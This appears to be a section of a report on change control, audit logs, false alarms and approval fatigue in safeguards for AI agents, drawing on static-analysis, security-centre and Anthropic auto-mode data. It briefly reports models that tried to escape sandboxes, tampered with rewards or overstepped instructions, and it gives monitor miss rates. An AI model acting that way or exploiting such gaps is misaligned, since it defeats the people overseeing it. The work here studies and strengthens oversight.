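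Newer rules for fully driverless vehicles go further by requiring both a data recorder and continuous monitoring and reporting of how the vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026). The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The main US catalogue of such rules is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), also known as SP 800-53, from NIST, the federal standards institute. A companion publication, SP 800-53B, sorts the controls into baselines for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. STIGViewer's *Configuration Change Control* puts formal change control only in the moderate and high baselines, while STIGViewer's *Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting* puts log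 review in all three. An organisation could therefore run a low-impact system with regular log reviews but no formal approval of changes.

The review control leaves each organisation to set its own review frequency. Tarleton State University's version, *AU-6*, calls for routine review "at a frequency appropriate for the level of risk" and gives no number, so an auditor would find it hard to call any interval a violation. A company that wants the control to limit detection delay has to write down a specific schedule, such as every Monday, and record who did each review.

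FedRAMP's *Change Management* (2026) states that cloud service providers' changes are "logged and monitored", and that providers make them by installing a new version from the repository instead of editing the running machine, wherever that is reasonable. If the invoice company followed the rule about installing new versions, an edit like the operator's would be a violation whatever it changed.

### Storage, privacy and search

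A log of setting changes takes up little storage. If the invoice company makes 500 changes a year and each entry is one kilobyte, the log grows by half a megabyte a year, and the company can keep it indefinitely. Transcripts of the agents' work take up far more, about 146 gigabytes a year at 8,000 actions a day and 50 kilobytes per action (400 megabytes a day).

Companies save space by deleting old records. The recorder under UN Regulation 157 overwrites its oldest entries when it is full, and a note in the regulation mentions a proposed capacity of 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use. A six-month limit on Anthropic's transcripts would probably have erased the January run before anyone looked for it. Anthropic should therefore base the limit on how long it has taken to discover past faults.

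Keeping these records for a long time makes privacy harder to protect. The change log names employees, and the transcripts contain suppliers' letters and bank details. Similarly, Anthropic planned to release one transcript with light redactions and held back the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

Append-only storage also makes it hard to delete personal data when someone has a right to have it deleted. The company can keep the name and a long random number in a separate table, and put only a hash of the two together in the chain. When it deletes the name and number, the chain remains valid, but nobody can recover the name. If the hash covered only the name, anyone could hash every employee's name and look for a match. UN Regulation 157 instead requires data read out after a crash to omit the date, the time and anything that identifies the car or its owner, where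 national law demands this. The readout gives the number of seconds before the crash, so an investigator can still follow the sequence.

The cost of searching grows with the number of records. Let *N* be the number of records, *a* the cost of the quick first look at one record, *b* the cost of a careful reading, and *f* the share that the first stage escalates:

```
cost of a two-stage search = N × a + N × f × b
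cost of reading everything = N × b
```

If 1.9% of records are escalated, as at Anthropic, and a careful reading takes 100 times as much work as a quick look, the two-stage search takes about one thirty-fourth as much work as reading everything carefully. Even the escalated records are too many for people to read. At one minute each, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work.

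Searching in two stages lowers coverage, because records that the first stage passes over get no careful reading. If each stage finds 90% of the incidents that reach it, the two together find 81%. Searching more records also doesn't necessarily uncover more incidents. The final search covered about 3,400 times as many records as the first one in July, but found no serious incidents beyond the four Anthropic already knew about.

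The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, and that almost no other developer could run a search of this size. A company that doesn't search its logs may therefore have less to report than one that does. Requiring companies to review their logs at set intervals would reduce that advantage.

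### The seven faults in the log

Two of the faults appear in the log as missing entries. To find them, an investigator has to compare the log with a list of servers, or match every switch-off with a later restoration. The table applies if each server logs every installation, and logs its effective configuration whenever that configuration changes.

| Fault | What the log contains | What the investigator can establish |
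|---|---|---|
| Open edit | The old and new value, the author and the approval | Who agreed to the change, and how long the filter was off |
| Indirect change | A new program version and `approval_policy=off (built-in default)` | Which release caused the loss, though no one edited the safeguard's line |
| Unreviewed change | An entry with `approval: none`, if server 5 reported the edit | Which account made the change, and which agent actions followed |
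| Partial rollout | Installation entries for seven servers | That server 8 missed the release, if the investigator knows there should be eight |
| False declaration | No change to any setting | Roughly when the monitor failed, from the date of its last report |
| Forgotten bypass | A switch-off in March with no restoration after it | How long approval was off without a valid exception, and which payments went out in that time |
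| Approved mistake | A complete entry with every approval and the stated reason | Which danger the reasoning left out, usually only after a loss |

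## What do false alarms cost?

Investigating a false alarm wastes time. If a check raises too many, people stop investigating its alarms, and the check no longer protects them from the dangerous changes it does detect. The number of false alarms depends partly on how good the check is, but more on how rare dangerous changes are.

### Four real alarms in 204

The invoice company is too small to show this, so imagine a larger company that makes 10,000 changes a month to its code and settings, 5 of them dangerous. An automated check flags 80% of the dangerous changes and mistakenly flags 2% of the harmless ones. All these figures are invented.

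```
true alarms   = 0.80 × 5      = 4
false alarms  = 0.02 × 9,995  ≈ 200
precision     = 4 / 204       ≈ 2%
```

The check wrongly flags 2% of harmless changes, and there are 1,999 harmless changes for every dangerous one, so nearly all of its alarms are false. Making it sensitive enough to flag all five dangerous changes would raise precision only to 2.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the error rate on harmless changes from 2% to 0.04%.

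It is easier to raise the *base rate*, the share of dangerous changes among those the company checks. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 changes touch a setting on a list of safety settings, and those 200 include 4 of the 5 dangerous changes. The company now runs the check only on those 200.

```
true alarms   = 0.80 × 4      = 3.2
false alarms  = 0.02 × 196    ≈ 3.9
precision     = 3.2 / 7.1     ≈ 45%
coverage      = 3.2 / 5       = 64%
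```

Engineers now get about seven alarms a month instead of 204, and nearly half of them are real. But coverage falls from 80% to 64%, so the company misses about ten more dangerous changes a year. These changes touch no listed setting, like the one that renamed the `human_approval` key.

The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because the check may be wrong more often on the 200 listed changes. Harmless edits to safety settings resemble dangerous edits more than other harmless edits do. If the check's error rate on the listed changes were 10%, it would raise about 20 false alarms, and its precision would be 14%.

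The safety team should keep the list up to date, because engineers whose changes trigger the check have a reason to shorten it. But developers are the first to know when a program gets a new safeguard, so the pipeline can reject any new setting until its author has marked it as safety-related or not. The safety team can then review those marks. The company can also recover some of the lost coverage by applying the list to the effective configuration, where the renamed key would count as a listed change.

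### What developers do with warnings

Much of the evidence on how developers respond to warnings comes from *static analysis*, in which a program looks for mistakes in source code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes several failed attempts to introduce it at the company. In 2006, Google began running a tool called FindBugs on all its Java code every night and listing the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers took part in a week devoted to the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640 (16% of those reviewed). Many of the warnings correctly identified bugs that were not worth fixing.

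Google now counts a warning as an *effective false positive* if developers take no useful action in response, even if the warning is correct. For example, about once a week a developer complained that a check on text formatting was wrong. The check was right every time, because the developers were using placeholders other than `%s`, the only one the function accepted. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain this.

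Google's limit on effective false positives depends on what the warning interrupts. Google allows none for a check that stops a program from compiling, and up to 10% for a check that shows warnings during code review. One of the engineers initially chose the 10% figure somewhat arbitrarily. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning, and if a check's "Not useful" rate goes above 10%, Google switches it off until its author has improved it. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times a day.

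The hypothetical check would exceed Google's limit on false alarms even after the company narrowed it, since more than half of its alarms would still be false. However, Google's limit covers all kinds of code problems, including style. A company can reasonably accept a higher share of false alarms from a check that raises only a handful of alarms a month, all about safeguards.

Facebook found that timing also affects whether developers act on reports. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), the company first ran its analysis tool Infer on its Android code every night. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the reported issues to the developers it thought best able to fix them. The developers ignored almost all of these issues, although the team believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false. When the team later ran the same analysis on each change during code review, developers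 fixed over 70% of the reported issues.

One reason developers gave was that a report about old code forces them to drop their current work and remember how that code works. The other was that the report may reach someone who has nothing to do with the problem. This was not a controlled experiment, because the nightly run and the review comments differed in more than timing. The nightly run also listed old problems in code that seemed to work, while the review comments covered only problems that the change had just introduced.

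Once a change has merged, an engineer has to fit any warning about it around other work. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) notes that one engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting and may spend hours on a problem that turns out to be noise. The state alert on a forgotten bypass has this disadvantage because it is designed to fire long after anyone was thinking about the change, so it should go to a named person who knows why the team switched the safeguard off.

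Facebook tolerates more false positives for security problems, where a missed bug can do more harm. Its security tool, Zoncolan, sends reports to a security engineer on duty, who comments on the code change when necessary. This spares developers most of the false alarms, but the security engineer has to judge code that someone else wrote.

### Correct alarms that nobody needs

Analysts in security operations centres, which watch organisations' networks for attacks, receive far more alarms. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million alerts that one centre received over four years, or about 79,000 a day. In slides on the study, Yang (2024) lists 227 reports of true attacks at the centre over two decades. Even if all 227 attacks had happened within the four years, there would have been only about one for every 500,000 alerts. The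 alerts' precision may be higher than this ratio, because a single attack can set off many alerts.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives, and two disagreed. The study collected opinions and did not count alarms, so the 99% in the title is not a measured rate. The interviewees attributed most of their false positives to *benign triggers*, which are alarms that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. For example, a tool may raise an alarm about an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system needs it.

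These alarms are already accurate, so a more accurate detector would not remove them. At the invoice company, an alarm about `log_only` on a test machine is a benign trigger, and it can be avoided only by telling the alert program which machines are for testing. The distinction between benign triggers and false positives may also explain why researchers disagree about the size of the problem. Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues, in which analysts did not consider false positives a significant issue.

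Distrust of alarms can also lead people to switch a safeguard off. In 2013, attackers installed malware at the US retailer Target to steal customers' card data. A new detection tool that had cost $1.6 million raised an alarm, and the security team in Bangalore passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but security staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this common, because false alarms make most security centres unwilling to let a tool act alone. Concern about false alarms also led to Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking.

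*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 analysts at a European centre on six cases based on real alarms from their own systems. The analysts correctly decided whether the alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Analysts with more expertise or confidence did not explain their decisions more accurately.

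The study included only 12 people from one centre, so it can't show how common this is. Still, an analyst who dismisses a harmless alarm for the wrong reason may later dismiss a real one for the same reason. In one case, a scheduled security scan set off the alarm. Anyone who looked up the source address in the centre's list of machines could easily recognise the scan, but without that information it looked like an intruder. An alert about a safety setting should therefore include the machine's purpose and any exception that applies to it.

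EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one chemical plant operator. The invented check is well within that limit, at 204 alarms a month, or little more than one per working hour. But EEMUA 191 assumes that each alarm requires the operator to do something. If 98% require nothing, people can still learn to ignore them, even at an acceptable rate.

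### Approving by habit

Permission prompts in programming agents have a similar effect. Each prompt asks the user to approve one action, and a prompt about a harmless action is much like a false alarm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97% in August 2026.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of requested actions are harmless, a careful user will approve 97% of requests, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do consider some requests.

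Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

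The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic published the result to support making auto mode the default. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during sessions, because they were the same throughout. In this experiment, a tired reviewer also added little to an automated check. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

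People are also more likely to get rid of prompts that seem pointless. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are as broad as the ones that Kapner and colleagues flagged in public repositories.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle such requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

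| Statement | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve them by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, under a three-hour deadline, read nothing and only tested the result. These accounts are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think they probably undercount the people who have become less careful. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

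Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. This matters for tools that learn from past answers which requests to stop showing. Letting people write the rules may not work better. They describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that participants had written in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants had chosen "ask" for most of the rules, and they then approved most of the overreaching actions when the system asked them.

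The invoice company's safeguard has this weakness. Under `human_approval: required`, an employee confirms every payment, and nearly all of them are correct. After a few months, she may confirm payments as automatically as the testers approved commands, and the settings file, startup log and self-test would still show that the safeguard is on.

### Flags that reviewers wrongly dismissed

People can also dismiss alarms by habit. Reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct flags on training environments, which kept the flawed environments in use longer than they should have been. Anthropic does not report how often this happened or what share of all flags were false, so it is unclear whether the reviewers were overworked or had learned that most flags were wrong.

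To test how much harm flawed training environments can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree there. The experiment concentrated the flawed environments, so it doesn't show what a few of them would do in a normal training run.

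Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work with the environments' owners to make flags more precise. It needs both measures because reviewers who must give more evidence to dismiss a flag will spend longer on each false alarm, and the backlog will grow unless there are fewer false alarms.

### One false alarm at each control

The same false alarm takes more time to handle at some controls than at others. The times in this table are invented. The last two columns show the total time per month for the broad check's 200 false alarms and the narrow check's 4.

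| Control | Who loses time | Time per false alarm | 200 a month | 4 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic comment at review | The author, who still has the change open | 5 minutes | 17 hours | 20 minutes |
| Policy check that blocks | The author and anyone waiting for the change | 30 minutes | 100 hours | 2 hours |
| Gradual release | The team whose release the system withdraws | 2 hours | 400 hours | 8 hours |
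| Startup check | An engineer, while the server stays off | 1 hour | 200 hours | 4 hours |
| Alert during the day | The engineer on duty | 15 minutes | 50 hours | 1 hour |
| Alert at night | The engineer on duty, who also works less well the next day | 3 hours | 600 hours | 12 hours |
| Search of the audit log | Whoever reads the entry | 5 minutes | 17 hours | 20 minutes |

At 200 a month, false alarms at night would use up the working time of almost four people. This is a strong reason to wake someone only for faults that could do serious harm before morning. Counting working hours also misses some of the damage, such as the delay when a policy check holds up an urgent repair. Running the control costs money even when it raises no alarms, as OpenAI's spending on monitoring shows.

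A check with low precision can still be worth the time it takes. If a blocked change takes 30 minutes to clear, the broad check uses 100 hours a month to stop four dangerous changes, or 25 hours for each. A company that could lose a large payment might gladly spend that time, as long as its engineers still read the alarms. An alert that people can easily ignore takes less time, but they may also ignore it when it matters, as Knight Capital's staff did with 97 emails.

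Designers can make false alarms less disruptive by changing what happens after one. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a mistaken block adds one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the run if it is unattended.

This limit helps explain a trade-off Anthropic made in auto mode. A fast filter judges each action first, and a slower stage re-examines whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions.

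| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With the fast filter alone, a session would reach 20 mistaken blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average (20 / 0.085), compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Long unattended runs would be nearly impossible with the filter alone, so Anthropic accepted more misses. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

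### What each remedy gives up

Narrowing a check lowers its coverage, but it can still stop more dangerous changes if people take the remaining alarms more seriously. Let *c* be the check's coverage and *r* the share of its correct alarms that people act on:

```
share of dangerous changes stopped = c × r
```

Suppose engineers act on half of the broad check's correct alarms (*r* = 0.5) and 90% of the narrow check's (*r* = 0.9). The broad check then stops 0.80 × 0.5, or 40%, of the dangerous changes, and the narrow one stops 0.64 × 0.9, or about 58%. At these coverages, the narrow check is better whenever the broad check's *r* is less than four-fifths of the narrow one's. A difference that large is plausible, because in Anthropic's experiment the share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell by about 70% over a long session. A company can measure *r* by planting dangerous changes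 and recording what share of the flagged ones people stop.

Another remedy is to warn before blocking. For its first month, a new rule only reports the changes it would have blocked, and the safety team corrects the rule before it can hold up anyone's work. Dangerous changes get through during that month unless someone acts on the warnings, and Google's developers ignored compiler warnings. Google's engineers instead corrected every existing case in the company's code, then made the check block from the start. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that 57% of the surveyed developers who received such a correction were happy with it and only 2% responded negatively.

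The invoice company can do the same in an afternoon, because it has one settings file. A larger company may need the warning period, or it can replay the rule on past changes as Meta does. A warning period needs an end date, because a rule that only warns is itself a safeguard in `log_only` mode, and it becomes a forgotten bypass if nobody switches it to blocking.

Expiring exceptions can also silence alarms about harmless cases, such as `log_only` on a test machine. But if an engineer moves that machine into production a week later, the alarm stays silent until the exception expires. The safety team can avoid this by making the exception depend on the reason for it, so that it applies only while the company's list of machines shows the machine is used for testing.

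Expiry dates also create work. If the company has 50 exceptions and each lasts 90 days, someone has to review about 200 renewals a year. Nearly all will be justified, so the reviewer may start approving them by habit. Longer terms for low-risk exceptions would mean fewer renewals.

Exceptions should apply to a whole team. Google once let individual developers customise FindBugs, and colleagues working on the same code then saw different warnings. It later allowed customisation only for whole projects. If each engineer on duty could mute alerts for themselves, nobody could be sure that anyone still received the alert about server 5.

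Salerno and colleagues suggest that a permission request should state whether the action can be undone, and warn more strongly when it can't. At the invoice company, a payment to a new bank account could require a separate confirmation, while payments to known accounts appear in a daily list. The employee would have fewer decisions to make and more reason to think about each one. But forty small payments to a known supplier would then go out before she saw them, so the list would need a limit on the total per supplier.
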